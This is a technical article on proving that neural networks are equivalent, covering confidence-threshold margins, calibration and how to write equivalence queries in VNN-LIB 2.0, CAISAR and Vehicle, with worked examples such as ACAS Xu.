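With two classes, S is exp(−m), so the confidence is at least κ exactly when m ≥ ln(κ/(1 − κ)). For κ = 0.9 this is ln 9, or about 2.2. With more classes, the confidence also depends on the scores below the runner-up. The sum S is smallest when those scores are very low, and largest when all K − 1 rivals tie, so it lies between exp(−m) and (K − 1)·exp(−m). This gives two bounds:

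```
necessary:    m ≥ ln(κ / (1 − κ))
sufficient:   m ≥ ln(κ / (1 − κ)) + ln(K − 1)
```

| Confidence threshold | Necessary margin, any K | Sufficient, K = 5 | Sufficient, K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1.39 | 2.20 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 3.58 | 4.39 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 5.98 | 6.79 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 8.29 | 9.10 |

A sound proof has to use the necessary margin. Every input with at least 90% confidence has a margin of at least 2.2, so a proof for all inputs with a margin of at least 2.2 covers all the confident ones. A verifier that used the sufficient margin for ten classes would skip an input with scores of 3 for one class, 0 for another and −10 for the rest. Its margin is 3, but its confidence is about 95%.

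However, the necessary margin also admits inputs whose confidence is below the threshold. If one of ten classes has a logit ln 9 above the other nine, which are tied, its confidence is only 50%. Teuber and colleagues show that the lowest confidence admitted with K classes is κ/(κ(2 − K) + K − 1), which for κ = 0.9 is 82% with three classes and 69% with five. A solver may therefore return a spurious counterexample, on which the networks disagree but f is not confident enough. Computing the softmax for that input shows whether the counterexample is spurious, and if it is, the search can continue.

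Athavale and colleagues' earlier conversion is more complicated. They write the confidence as a sigmoid, 1/(1 + exp(−t)), of the difference t between the highest score and a smooth maximum of the others. They then replace the smooth maximum with the ordinary one and the sigmoid with 35 straight segments. In the paper, the lower bound has + ln(K − 1) inside the sigmoid, but the sign must be negative, because with three equal scores softmax gives each class 1/3, while the printed bound would be 2/3. With three classes, their approximation can be off by about 0.17 at any threshold, so a proof for 90% confidence has to include inputs with confidence down to about 73%. The error in Teuber and colleagues' conversion shrinks to zero as κ approaches 1.

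ε-equivalence preserves the class wherever f's margin exceeds 2ε. Since 90% confidence guarantees a margin of about 2.2, ε-equivalence on Y with ε = 1 is enough to prove confidence-based equivalence at κ = 0.9, for any number of classes. At 99%, ε can be as large as 2.29. At 50%, the guaranteed margin is zero, so no positive ε is enough.

### Confidence and pairs of inputs

The idea of exempting unsure answers came from work on a single network. The confidence-based two-safety of Athavale and colleagues compares two inputs x and x′ to one network:

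```
cond(x, x′) and conf(f(x)) > κ  ⟹  class(f(x)) = class(f(x′))
```

For robustness, cond requires each coordinate of x′ to be within a given tolerance of the corresponding coordinate of x. For fairness, it requires the sensitive attributes, such as gender, to differ while the other attributes stay within their tolerances. The distance between two values of a categorical attribute is 0 if they are the same and 1 otherwise, so a tolerance of 0.5 keeps the attribute fixed.

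For robustness, the property allows the class to change at a decision boundary, provided that f becomes confident only at some distance from the boundary. With a tolerance of 0.1, f in the loan example satisfies the property for thresholds above about 88%, because that is its confidence at a distance of 0.1 from its boundary. A larger tolerance requires a higher threshold. If the tolerance is large enough to pair every input with every other, a network that predicts both classes can satisfy the property only if its confidence never exceeds the threshold.

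Athavale and colleagues trained small networks, with up to 50 neurons each, on four public datasets. One of these, German Credit, rates loan applicants as good or bad risks. A search over confidence thresholds gave 0.75 as the lowest at which the German Credit network is robust, and they state that this holds for all input distances. Taken literally, the result is vacuous because it implies that no input has more than 75% confidence. The solver found counterexamples at lower thresholds, so the network does give both answers. An input with more than 75% confidence would therefore form a counterexample with any input of the other class, and the proof rules out such counterexamples. Athavale and colleagues do warn that a network with low confidence can be vacuously safe.

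Their fairness results show how high a threshold may have to be. For a network trained on COMPAS data, which concern defendants' risk of reoffending, they proved fairness with respect to ethnicity only above 99.9% confidence. The network's actual confidence on a counterexample was 96.9%, so the property fails for thresholds below that. Their approximation leaves it undecided between 96.9% and 99.9%. For gender, the solver found counterexamples at every threshold.

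Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, argue that the 2024 definition can be too strict. That definition counts a change from 91% "approve" to 51% "reject" as a violation, even if a person reviews every answer below 90%. Their symmetric version requires the same class only when both answers are confident. They verified it on networks with up to 500 ReLUs in a layer or 561 inputs. One could relax equivalence similarly by also exempting inputs on which the candidate is unsure. That would suit a system that refers the candidate's uncertain answers to a person, but not one that acts on every answer.

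### How much the proofs cover

Teuber and colleagues report their results on confidence-based equivalence by confidence threshold and box size, and these do not directly give a share of the input space. Their main test uses networks that sort particle jets at CERN's Large Hadron Collider into five classes. They made 40 candidates by pruning four reference networks to different degrees and retraining them. They tested each candidate with five boxes, extending from 0.1 to 3 standard deviations, and eight confidence thresholds, from 50% to 99.99999%.

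The boxes contain very different shares of the jets. Each jet has 16 input values. If these were independent and normally distributed, a box extending one standard deviation in each direction would contain only 0.2% of jets, because all 16 values have to fall inside it. Two standard deviations would contain about 47%, and three about 96%. The confidence threshold then removes some of these jets.

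Teuber and colleagues' tool, VeryDiff, proved 77 of the 1,600 queries, while 1,427 had real counterexamples. Many of the failures are unsurprising, since heavy pruning had reduced some candidates' accuracy from about 75% to below 50%. VeryDiff proved equivalence at 90% confidence for a candidate with a tenth of its neurons removed. A simpler method ran out of time on that query after certifying only 19% of the input space. The highest threshold requires a margin of about 16, and Teuber and colleagues call a proof at that level an extremely limited guarantee.

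Results were better for networks that distinguish two varieties of rice, where the conversion to a margin is exact. VeryDiff proved 347 of 1,152 queries for pruned and retrained candidates. These candidates remained 92% to 93% accurate, even after losing 90% of their neurons.

### When the confidence is wrong

Softmax turns any scores into numbers that look like probabilities, but nothing ensures that they match how often the network is right. A network is calibrated if, for example, 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. A miscalibrated reference network can give wrong answers with high confidence. Teuber and colleagues assume that users trust the reference network, including its confidence, while Athavale and colleagues leave calibration to a separate field of research.

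The guarantee does not depend on calibration, because g gives the same answer as f wherever f's confidence reaches κ, whether or not that answer is correct. If only 80% of f's answers on those inputs are correct, g is correct on the same 80%, so replacing f with g neither adds nor removes errors there.

Calibration affects which inputs the guarantee covers. If f's approval score were 2(x − 0.50) instead of 20(x − 0.50), its decisions would be the same, but its confidence would never exceed about 73%. At κ = 0.9 the property would then hold for every candidate, even one that approved exactly the applications that f rejects. If the reference is overconfident, more inputs reach the threshold and are covered, which makes the property harder to satisfy.

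A common way to calibrate a network is to divide all its scores by a constant. This doesn't change the network's answers, only the numerical value of each confidence threshold. With two classes and a constant of 2, a calibrated confidence of 90% requires a margin of 4.4 between the original scores, which is an original confidence of 98.8%. A proof that covers inputs with an original confidence of at least 90% therefore covers more inputs than a calibrated threshold of 90% requires.

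### A probability distribution

A set treats all its inputs as equally important, although some are far more common than others. The loan networks disagree only on scores between 0.50 and 0.53, which make up 3% of the domain. The networks would disagree on 20% of applications if 20% of applicants had such scores, and on none if no applicant did.

A bound on the disagreement rate takes into account how often each input occurs, and one can estimate the rate from a sample without a solver. The bound does not identify the inputs on which the networks differ, and it does not protect against someone who searches for them. Even at a rate of 0.1%, the networks could disagree every time on a type of case that makes up one in 2,000 inputs. If the input distribution changes, the bound may no longer hold.

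A proof of confidence-based equivalence can itself bound the disagreement rate. Suppose 85% of applications fall within Y and receive at least 90% confidence from the reference network. If the proof holds at κ = 0.9, the networks can disagree only on the other 15%.

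## Writing the property in VNN-LIB 2.0

A VNN-LIB file contains only the query. The networks are stored in separate ONNX files, so a verifier can check the same files that will be deployed.

### What version 1.0 could not express

A query in version 1.0 was a list of assertions about numbered variables. X0, X1 and so on were the elements of the network's input tensor (an array of numbers with any number of dimensions), and Y0, Y1 and so on were the elements of its output tensor. For example, `(assert (<= Y0 Y1))` required the first output not to exceed the second. These names covered only a single run of one network with one input tensor and one output tensor, so users could not write equivalence or monotonicity directly.

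The usual workaround was to merge several networks into one ONNX file. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) object in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that a solver then cannot share bounds between copies of the same network, and that the merged file is not what runs in deployment.

Even some properties of a single network needed workarounds. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark that compares a controller's output with a linear function of its input. Because the property depends on both, the benchmark's designers added a connection that copies the input into the output tensor. The designers of another benchmark, on power grids, built sines and cosines into the network because the language has no trigonometric functions. In version 2.0, an assertion can mix inputs and outputs, so the copy is no longer needed,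 but sines and cosines must still be built into the network.

Version 1.0 also had no formal grammar, and solvers accepted incompatible variants of it. It is unclear what arithmetic it supported. Roy and colleagues write that version 2.0 provides the same arithmetic operations as version 1.0, while Ladner and colleagues list linear arithmetic constraints among the features version 1.0 lacked.

Daggitt announced VNN-LIB 2.0 in December 2025 in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*. Roy and colleagues published its theoretical foundations in May 2026.

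### Declarations and assertions

A version 2.0 query begins with the version number, then declares one or more networks, and ends with the assertions. Each declaration gives a network a name and lists its inputs and outputs. Every input and output has a variable name, an element type such as float32, and a shape such as [1,10].

Users specify the ONNX file for each declared network when they start the solver, not in the declaration, so the same query works for many pairs of networks. The solver matches the declared inputs and outputs to those in the file by order, so the query still works after a re-export that renames them, but not after one that reorders them. If a network has two inputs of the same shape and type, and the candidate's file lists them in the opposite order, a type checker cannot detect the mix-up.

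In an assertion, the operator comes before its arguments. The comparisons are <, <=, >, >=, == and !=, the arithmetic operations are +, − and *, and the logical connectives are `and` and `or`. There is no `not`, so "not a ≤ b" must be written as "a > b". Indices start at 0, so X[0,2] is the third element in the first row of X. An index must select a single element, so one comparison cannot cover a whole tensor.

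The solver may assign any values to the declared inputs, and the networks then determine the outputs. The query is satisfiable if at least one assignment makes every assertion true, and unsatisfiable otherwise. To prove a property, the user therefore has to negate it by hand and check that the resulting query is unsatisfiable.

### ε-equivalence, written out

The following query compares two networks that each have the five inputs and five outputs of an ACAS Xu network. Each scaled input lies between 0 and 0.1, and ε is 0.05. Semicolons start comments.

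```
(vnnlib-version 2.0)

; the reference network
(declare-network f
  (declare-input  X real [1,5])
  (declare-output Y real [1,5]))

; the candidate network
(declare-network g
  (isomorphic-to f)
  (declare-input  U real [1,5])
  (declare-output V real [1,5]))

; X lies in the box
(assert (and (>= X[0,0] 0.0) (<= X[0,0] 0.1)
             (>= X[0,1] 0.0) (<= X[0,1] 0.1)
             (>= X[0,2] 0.0) (<= X[0,2] 0.1)
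             (>= X[0,3] 0.0) (<= X[0,3] 0.1)
             (>= X[0,4] 0.0) (<= X[0,4] 0.1)))

; both networks receive the same input
(assert (and (== X[0,0] U[0,0])
             (== X[0,1] U[0,1])
             (== X[0,2] U[0,2])
             (== X[0,3] U[0,3])
             (== X[0,4] U[0,4])))

; at least one output differs by more than 0.05
(assert (or (> (- Y[0,0] V[0,0]) 0.05) (> (- V[0,0] Y[0,0]) 0.05)
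            (> (- Y[0,1] V[0,1]) 0.05) (> (- V[0,1] Y[0,1]) 0.05)
            (> (- Y[0,2] V[0,2]) 0.05) (> (- V[0,2] Y[0,2]) 0.05)
            (> (- Y[0,3] V[0,3]) 0.05) (> (- V[0,3] Y[0,3]) 0.05)
            (> (- Y[0,4] V[0,4]) 0.05) (> (- V[0,4] Y[0,4]) 0.05)))
```

The query contains 25 comparisons. Ten keep X in the box, five make U equal to X, and ten describe the violation. Each output needs two comparisons in the last assertion because either network's score may be higher. The query is satisfiable exactly when some x in the box gives |fᵢ(x) − gᵢ(x)| > 0.05 for at least one output i. "Unsatisfiable" therefore means the two networks are ε-equivalent on the box. If the query is satisfiable, the solver returns values for X and U, and anyone can run both networks on them to confirm the difference.

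The five equalities are easy to forget because the query is well formed without them. Without the equalities, the solver can run f on one input and g on another, and U has no bounds. In the loan example, the approval scores 20(x − 0.50) and 20(x − 0.53) differ by 0.6 on every common input. With untied inputs, the solver could run f on 0.60 and g on 0.50, giving scores of 2 and −0.6 and an apparent difference of 2.6. A missing equality never causes a false proof, because it only allows the solver more assignments, but it does cause false counterexamples.

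The equalities can also convert units. If f takes a distance in metres and g takes it in kilometres, the first equality becomes `(== X[0,0] (* 1000.0 U[0,0]))`.

Mistakes that make a query impossible to satisfy are more dangerous. If the last assertion used `and` instead of `or`, Y[0,0] and V[0,0] would each have to exceed the other. No input can achieve this, so a solver would report "unsatisfiable" for any two networks. A lower bound accidentally set above the upper bound has the same effect. Two trial runs catch many such mistakes. The query should be unsatisfiable when f and g are the same file, and satisfiable when g is a copy of f with 1 added to its first output.

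### Top-1 equivalence and the size of queries

Top-1 equivalence needs a different final assertion. A counterexample is an input on which some class has the highest score in f but not in g. For three classes, the assertion is:

```
(assert (or
  (and (>= Y[0,0] Y[0,1]) (>= Y[0,0] Y[0,2])
       (or (> V[0,1] V[0,0]) (> V[0,2] V[0,0])))
  (and (>= Y[0,1] Y[0,0]) (>= Y[0,1] Y[0,2])
       (or (> V[0,0] V[0,1]) (> V[0,2] V[0,1])))
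  (and (>= Y[0,2] Y[0,0]) (>= Y[0,2] Y[0,1])
       (or (> V[0,0] V[0,2]) (> V[0,1] V[0,2])))))
```

Each `and` covers one class. With K classes, it contains K − 1 comparisons that give that class the highest score in f, and another K − 1 that let some other class beat it in g. The whole assertion has 2K(K − 1) comparisons, which is 12 for three classes, 180 for ten and 1,998,000 for 1,000. With 1,000 classes, it would take up roughly 45 MB of text. For ACAS Xu, where the lowest score wins, whoever writes the property has to reverse every comparison.

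Whether each comparison is strict determines how the query treats ties. The query above uses >= for f and > for g, which matches the definition of Teuber and colleagues. With > for both networks, an input on which two classes tie for the highest score in f can never be a counterexample. With >= for both, the query is wrong because the solver can report a counterexample even when f and g are the same network. This happens when two classes tie for the highest score, since one class then satisfies the condition for f and the other satisfies the condition for g.

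Not every tool accepts strict comparisons. Ladner and colleagues report that one 2026 competitor, Agate, did not support them when its developer submitted it. Replacing > with >= in the ε-equivalence query does little harm, because the only change is that a difference of exactly 0.05 counts as a violation. In the top-1 query, one can instead require the other class to lead by a small amount, with `(>= (- V[0,1] V[0,0]) 0.001)`. Even after a proof, g may still choose a different class from f by a lead of less than 0.001.

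Confidence-based equivalence takes as many comparisons as top-1 equivalence. VNN-LIB has no exponential function, so the query cannot contain softmax, only the margin that a confidence threshold implies. For 90% confidence, `(>= Y[0,0] Y[0,1])` becomes `(>= (- Y[0,0] Y[0,1]) 2.197)`, and the other comparisons for f change in the same way. The exact margin is ln 9, about 2.1972, and should be rounded down because a value of 2.2 would leave out some inputs with just over 90% confidence.

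A one-sided relation can be much shorter than full equivalence. Suppose theX property is that a candidate network g never advises "clear of conflict" where the reference network f advises a turn. The query uses four comparisons to make "clear of conflict" the lowest score in g, and four to let another advisory score lower in f. Full top-1 equivalence for the same five advisories takes 40 comparisons.

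The norm also affects the size of an ε-equivalence query. The L2 norm needs only one comparison, between the sum of the squared differences and ε², but the solver must support multiplication of variables. The L1 norm is harder to express because VNN-LIB has no absolute value. The sum of the absolute differences exceeds ε exactly when, for some choice of a plus or minus sign for each difference, the signed sum exceeds ε. With m outputs, there are 2^m such choices. The table gives the number of comparisons needed to describe the violation when the query lists every case.

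| Relation | Formula for m outputs | 5 outputs | 10 outputs | 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε-equivalence, L∞ | 2m | 10 | 20 | 2,000 |
| ε-equivalence, L1 | 2^m | 32 | 1,024 | about 10³⁰¹ |
| Top-1 equivalence | 2m(m − 1) | 40 | 180 | 1,998,000 |
| Class chosen by f is in the top two of g | m(m − 1)² | 80 | 810 | 998,001,000 |

Some tools need the query in disjunctive normal form, a single `or` over groups of comparisons joined by `and`. The VNN-LIB project's Python package can convert queries to this form, but the conversion makes top-1 queries longer. The converted query has a separate group of K comparisons for each pair of a class that f might choose and a different class that beats it in g. With ten classes, the query grows from 180 comparisons to 900, and with 1,000 classes it grows to 999 million. One can also split the query into K smaller ones, one for each class that f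 might choose. The property holds if all of them are unsatisfiable. If an earlier proof shows that f chooses the same class on the whole input set, one of these queries is enough.

Larger inputs make every query longer, whatever the relation. An image with 3 colour channels and 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 elements. Requiring two such images to be equal takes 150,528 equalities, and a box around one of them takes another 301,056 comparisons. Cordeiro and colleagues criticised version 1.0 because its queries grow with the size of the tensors even when the mathematical statement fits on one line. Version 2.0 declares a whole tensor in one line but still constrains it element by element. Faster parsing helps with such files, and Daggitt reports that the parsers released with the standard are between 2 and 1,000 times faster than those in some existing solvers.

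### Connecting one network to another

An equality can also tie the output of one network to the input of another. Suppose that a camera network estimates a distance, a steering network turns this distance into an angle, and an engineer wants to replace the camera network with a smaller one. The following declarations and assertions compare the steering angles that result:

```
(declare-network camera
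  (declare-input  image  real [1,3,64,64])
  (declare-output dist   real [1,1]))
(declare-network small_camera
  (declare-input  image2 real [1,3,64,64])
  (declare-output dist2  real [1,1]))
(declare-network steer
  (declare-input  d      real [1,1])
  (declare-output angle  real [1,1]))
(declare-network steer_copy
  (equal-to steer)
  (declare-input  d2     real [1,1])
  (declare-output angle2 real [1,1]))

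(assert (and (== dist[0,0] d[0,0]) (== dist2[0,0] d2[0,0])))
(assert (or (> (- angle[0,0] angle2[0,0]) 0.05)
            (> (- angle2[0,0] angle[0,0]) 0.05)))
```

The complete query also needs bounds on the pixels and 12,288 equalities between the two images. If the query is unsatisfiable, replacing the camera network changes the steering angle by at most 0.05. This bound can hold even where the two distance estimates are far apart, for example because the steering network is insensitive to differences between distant obstacles.

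Equalities between an output and an input are sensitive to rounding. A solver that works with real numbers may return a value for d that differs in its last digits from the distance the camera network computes, so the counterexample fails an exact check. At VNN-COMP 2026, the organisers gave full points for counterexamples that satisfied the output constraints only to within 0.0001, but did not use these counterexamples to overturn another tool's proof.

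Connected networks can also make queries shorter. A small auxiliary network that outputs the largest of K numbers can take the scores of f as input, and a second copy can take the scores of g. A counterexample to top-1 equivalence is then an input on which some class reaches the maximum in f but stays below the maximum in g. For 1,000 classes, this takes 2,000 comparisons and 2,000 equalities instead of 1,998,000 comparisons. A similar network that adds up absolute values makes the L1 norm practical. The files for f and g do not change, but the solver must also analyse the extra networks.

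### Repeated and related networks

The line `(equal-to steer)` in the last example declares a second use of the same network. Two-safety properties need such a line. For example, to check that a larger floor area never lowers a predicted house price, one declares the price network twice, requires the first floor area to be at most the second, sets each of the other inputs equal across the two copies, and asserts that the first price is higher than the second. An equal-to line does not make the two copies' inputs equal, since they often have to differ.

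Equal-to means that both declarations use the same ONNX file. An equal-to line between a network and a copy with reordered neurons therefore makes the query invalid, even though both compute the same function. The line cannot help to prove equivalence, because it applies only where equivalence is already certain.

An `isomorphic-to` line covers networks with the same graph of operations but possibly different weights. The shapes of their inputs and outputs must match, but the element types may differ. Roy and colleagues mention retraining and quantisation as typical uses. Pruning that sets individual weights to zero also preserves the graph. Pruning that removes whole neurons changes the layer sizes, so the neurons of the two networks no longer correspond one to one. A distilled student usually has fewer or smaller layers than its teacher. Neither such a student nor a network with neurons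 removed is isomorphic to its original, but one can still compare the two in VNN-LIB by leaving the line out.

Both kinds of line must refer to an earlier declaration that contains neither kind of line, so a third copy of a network must refer to the first copy, not the second. Roy and colleagues chose this rule to prevent circular references and make the relationships easier for solvers to track.

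Removing an equal-to or isomorphic-to line from a valid query never changes the answer. The line is there so that the solver can transfer deductions, such as bounds on the neurons, from one network to the other. Roy and colleagues claim that this drastically improves efficiency, but they report no measurements. One could test the claim by running the same solver on the same queries with and without the line. Teuber and colleagues give one reason to expect a gain from relating the networks, which is that approximation errors add up when a solver analyses each network independently.

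### Hidden layers

A declaration can also make an intermediate result available to the assertions. For a layer of 50 neurons, one adds a line between the inputs and the outputs:

```
(declare-hidden Z real [1,50] "relu_3")
```

The last item is the name of the intermediate tensor in the ONNX file. The solver matches inputs and outputs by order but finds a hidden tensor by its name, so re-exporting the network breaks the query if the name changes.

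Hidden tensors can express the activation patterns of Geng and colleagues as an input set. If Z holds the output of a ReLU layer, `(> Z[0,4] 0.0)` restricts the search to inputs that activate the fifth neuron, and `(== Z[0,7] 0.0)` to those that leave the eighth inactive. One can also declare a hidden tensor in each network and require the two to stay close, for example to check that a compressed encoder still produces nearly the same internal representation.

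### Types, versions and solver support

Both sides of a comparison must have the same element type. The standard does not convert between types, even from float16 to float32, where the conversion would lose nothing. The type checker therefore rejects any comparison between a reference network's float32 outputs and its quantised version's int8 outputs, and any equality between a float32 input and an int8 input. Constants have types too, and 0.05 is not an int8 value. These rules cover only the tensors that the query declares, so a quantised network that uses 8-bit numbers internally but has float32 inputs and outputs can appear in a float32 query.

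An author can avoid the restriction by giving every declared tensor the type real, as in the queries above. The type checker then ignores the number types in the ONNX files and checks only the shapes. But this also permits the solver to treat the networks as functions on real numbers. Computers run them with rounded arithmetic, so a proof may not hold for the deployed networks. Many solvers already treated networks this way implicitly. Roy and colleagues kept these solvers within the standard by making the permission explicit in the query.

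The networks in a query must also use the same version of the ONNX operator set (opset). A two-year-old reference network and a new candidate may well use different opsets, in which case the solver should stop with an error. Converting one file solves the problem, but the proof then applies to the converted file. Roy and colleagues mention ongoing discussions about relaxing this rule for compatible opsets.

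Solvers may support only part of the language. The standard defines subsets, such as queries without products of variables, and a command that solvers use to report what they support. A tool that handles only one network can therefore adopt version 2.0 and reject queries with several. The VNN-LIB project collects the reported capabilities in a searchable database. At VNN-COMP 2026, four benchmarks were available only in version 2.0. One compares isomorphic ACAS Xu networks, and another checks the monotonicity of ACAS Xu networks.

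### Network theories and the Agda formalisation

The meaning of a query depends on what its networks compute, which ONNX does not formally define. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that the ONNX documentation explains convolution, one of the most common operations in image networks, in a single sentence without mathematics. In 2024 a working group began to define a subset of ONNX for safety-related systems, but as of 2026 it had not announced a release date. ONNX also keeps changing, so a language that depended on one version would soon be out of date.

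Roy and colleagues therefore define VNN-LIB relative to a "network theory", which specifies everything about a network format that the language depends on. This includes the available number types, the rules for deciding whether a model matches a declaration and whether two models are isomorphic, and the function that each model computes. The theory also defines comparisons and arithmetic operations, because they work differently for floating-point numbers than for real numbers. Each ONNX opset can have its own theory while the rules of VNN-LIB remain the same. Real-valued queries use a second theory that replaces all number types with the real numbers. A theory for another format, such as PyTorch's, would work too.

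This separation makes the language precise but does not resolve ambiguities in ONNX. For example, VNN-LIB defines exactly how assertions about f and g combine, but two solvers can still give different answers to the same query if the ONNX documentation doesn't specify how an operation in f handles a special case.

Roy and colleagues also wrote the whole standard in Agda, a language in which a computer checks definitions and proofs. These checks rule out inconsistencies between the grammar, the type rules and the meaning of queries, which might go unnoticed in an ordinary document. The Agda version does not show that any solver is correct, but developers can use it as a starting point for such proofs, for instance to show that a program that simplifies queries never changes the answer.

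### Properties that the language cannot express

A VNN-LIB query has the form "there is an assignment of inputs that makes all assertions true". Its negation has the form "for all inputs, the property holds", which covers equivalence, monotonicity and the one-sided relations, but not properties that alternate between "for all" and "there is". Suppose an engineer compresses a network f, which generates images from random vectors, into a smaller network g. g may produce the same images from different vectors, and the engineer may only require that for every vector z there is a vector z′ such that f(z) and g(z′) differ by at most ε. A counterexample would be a vector z for which every z′ fails. No single assignment of inputs can establish this, so the property cannot be written as a VNN-LIB query. The language can only express the stronger requirement that f and g produce nearly the same image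 from the same vector.

A query also returns only yes or no, so finding the smallest ε for which two networks are equivalent requires a series of queries with different values of ε. If the smallest ε is known to lie between 0 and 1, ten queries that each halve the range determine it to within 0.001.

VNN-LIB has no probabilities either, so a query cannot state a bound on the disagreement rate between two models.

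## Using higher-level languages and merging the networks into one

A VNN-LIB query lists constraints on individual numbers. The ε-equivalence query for two five-input networks needed 25 comparisons, and its author had to negate the property by hand. In a higher-level language, the author states the property in notation close to mathematics, and a compiler negates it and writes the queries.

In a higher-level language, one `forall` over the positions of a vector replaces a separate comparison for each element, so the same line works for five inputs or 150,528. Users can name a condition such as "the intruder is distant and slow" and reuse it, or load a dataset and require a property to hold around every example in it. Networks are written as functions, and one formula can apply several of them. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2022) point out in *Vehicle* that solvers instead treat a network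 as a relation between input and output variables. Anyone writing a query directly therefore has to break an expression such as g(f(x)) into pieces and connect them with equalities.

### Inputs in real units

Software usually normalises each raw input, such as a distance in metres or an angle in degrees, by subtracting a mean and dividing by a range before passing it to the network. The network's file often omits this step. A property about aircraft at least 55,947 feet apart must therefore be converted to use the scaled inputs before a solver can check it. *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025) discusses the resulting "embedding gap" between the property an engineer states and the one a solver checks. If the conversion contains a mistake, the solver can correctly prove a property that differs from the one the engineer stated.

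Their specification for ACAS Xu multiplies the network's score for clear of conflict by about 373.95 and adds about 7.52 to return it to its original scale. The threshold of 1,500 therefore corresponds to a network output of about 3.991, and a query about the unmodified file has to contain that number. Tolerances also change scale, but only by the multiplier, because the added constant cancels when one score is subtracted from another. If two networks both use this conversion, ε = 0.05 allows their scores on the original scale to differ by up to about 18.7.

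Two networks are harder to compare when their inputs are normalised differently, as can happen after retraining on new data. Suppose the software around the reference f converts a speed s to (s − 100)/50, while the software around the candidate g uses (s − 110)/50. A speed of 160 becomes 1.2 for f and 1.0 for g. A query that sets the two scaled inputs equal would, for example, run f at a speed of 150 and g at 160, and could report a difference that never occurs at any single speed. The correct constraint is that f's scaled input exceeds g's by 0.2. In a higher-level language, the author writes both conversions as functions of the same s, and the compiler is responsible for producing the correct constraint.

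### Equality up to a tolerance in CAISAR

CAISAR is an open-source platform from CEA List, a French research institute. It extends Why3, a platform for proving programs correct, and uses Why3's language, WhyML. Alberti and colleagues give the following example, here with the networks renamed f and g:

```
goal equality_up_to_delta:
  let f = Model.read_model "f.onnx" in
  let g = Model.read_model "g.onnx" in
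  let delta = (0.125:t) in
  forall x. Vector.has_length x 5 ->
    (forall i. 0 <= i < Vector.length x ->
       0.0 .<= x[i] .<= 1.0) ->
    let y = f @@ x in
    let v = g @@ x in
    .- delta .<= y[0] .- v[0] .<= delta
```

The first line names the property, and the next two load the networks from their ONNX files. The fourth sets the tolerance δ to 0.125, and `t` is the type of floating-point numbers. Because 0.125 has an exact binary representation, it introduces no rounding error.

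The outer `forall` introduces the input x and fixes its length at 5. CAISAR needs the length because it later replaces the vector with five separate numbers, and it cannot handle a `forall` over a vector of unknown length. The inner `forall` restricts each element to the range from 0 to 1. A dot before an operator marks it as a floating-point operator; comparisons on the index i have no dot because i is an integer.

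The operator `@@` applies a model to a vector. Both networks receive the same x, so users do not have to remember to write the equalities that connect the inputs in VNN-LIB. The last line requires the difference between the networks' first outputs to lie between −0.125 and 0.125.

The last line of the example compares only element 0 of the output vectors, although Alberti and colleagues introduce the example as a limit on how far the vectors differ. Two networks that output (0.3, 2) and (0.3, 9) would satisfy it. To get ε-equivalence in the L∞ norm, one can put `forall j. 0 <= j < Vector.length y ->` before the last line and replace both zeros in square brackets with `j`. The changelog on OCaml's *package caisar* page (2025) lists support for the length of a network's output vector under version 4.0, from June 2025.

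### Building the merged network

CAISAR's developers wanted to use existing solvers unmodified, but those solvers accepted only one network per query. Earlier versions let users write properties of several networks but could not turn them into queries, according to the release announcement *CAISAR release 2.0, a platform for characterizing AI safety and robustness*. Since version 2.0, released in June 2024, CAISAR has been able to merge the networks and part of the property into one ONNX file, but only for certain patterns of formula.

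An ONNX file describes a graph whose nodes are operations and whose edges carry numbers between them. CAISAR searches the formula from the top down for terms that VNN-LIB 1.0 cannot express. It generates graph nodes that compute each such term, then replaces the term in the formula with a reference to the new output. An application of a network becomes a copy of that network's graph, a sum becomes an Add node, and a difference becomes a Sub node. Gather nodes pick single numbers out of a vector, and Concat nodes join numbers into a vector.

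For the equality property, the merged network has five inputs, which feed both f and g. Gather nodes select the first output of each, and a Sub node subtracts one from the other to give a single output d. This turns the property into an ordinary one about a single network, that if all five inputs lie between 0 and 1, then d lies between −0.125 and 0.125. Its query needs ten comparisons for the inputs and two for d.

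Alberti and colleagues explain the general method with two networks, nn₁ with one input and nn₂ with two. Each has one output. The property is that, for all x₀, x₁ and ε within given bounds,

```
nn₂(nn₁(x₁), x₁ + ε) + nn₁(x₀) > 0
```

Here ε is a disturbance to an input, not a tolerance. The formula uses nn₁ twice, feeds one of its results into nn₂, and adds ε to an input. CAISAR builds a network nn₃ with the three inputs x₀, x₁ and ε. One Add node computes x₁ + ε, and a copy of nn₁ processes x₁. A Concat node joins the two results to form the input of nn₂. A second copy of nn₁ processes x₀, and a final Add node adds its output to that of nn₂. The property becomes nn₃(x₀, x₁, ε) > 0.

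For example, suppose nn₁ doubles its input and nn₂ subtracts its second input from its first. With x₀ = 1, x₁ = 3 and ε = 0.5, the first copy of nn₁ gives 6, the sum x₁ + ε is 3.5, and nn₂ gives 2.5. The other copy of nn₁ gives 2, so nn₃ outputs 4.5.

The property can still be hard to prove after the networks are merged. Suppose the bounds are 0 to 1 for x₀, 1 to 2 for x₁ and 0 to 0.5 for ε. The output of nn₃ simplifies to x₁ − ε + 2x₀, which is at least 0.5, so the property holds. A solver that keeps only a range for each node computes that nn₁(x₁) is at least 2 and x₁ + ε is at most 2.5, so it cannot rule out that nn₂ outputs −0.5. This output would require x₁ to be 1 in one branch of the graph and 2 in the other. To prove the property, the solver has to track how both branches depend on x₁, or split the input region into smaller pieces.

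### Keeping the networks separate with Vehicle

In VNN-LIB 2.0, the same property can be written without merging the networks. The query declares nn₁ twice and nn₂ once, and sets the first input of nn₂ equal to the output of one copy of nn₁. However, a query may contain only the networks' own variables, and ε is not one of them. If t is the second input of nn₂, then ε = t − x₁, so the bounds on ε become bounds on t − x₁.

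Vehicle automates such substitutions. *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries* (Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey) illustrates its compiler with a formula that applies f to the pair (a₀ + a₁, a₀ − a₁), where a₀ and a₁ must be positive. The compiler first replaces the application of f with new variables for its inputs, x₀ and x₁, and for its output. It then solves x₀ = a₀ + a₁ and x₁ = a₀ − a₁ to get a₀ = (x₀ + x₁)/2 and a₁ = (x₀ − x₁)/2. The resulting query requires both expressions to be positive and no longer contains a₀ or a₁.

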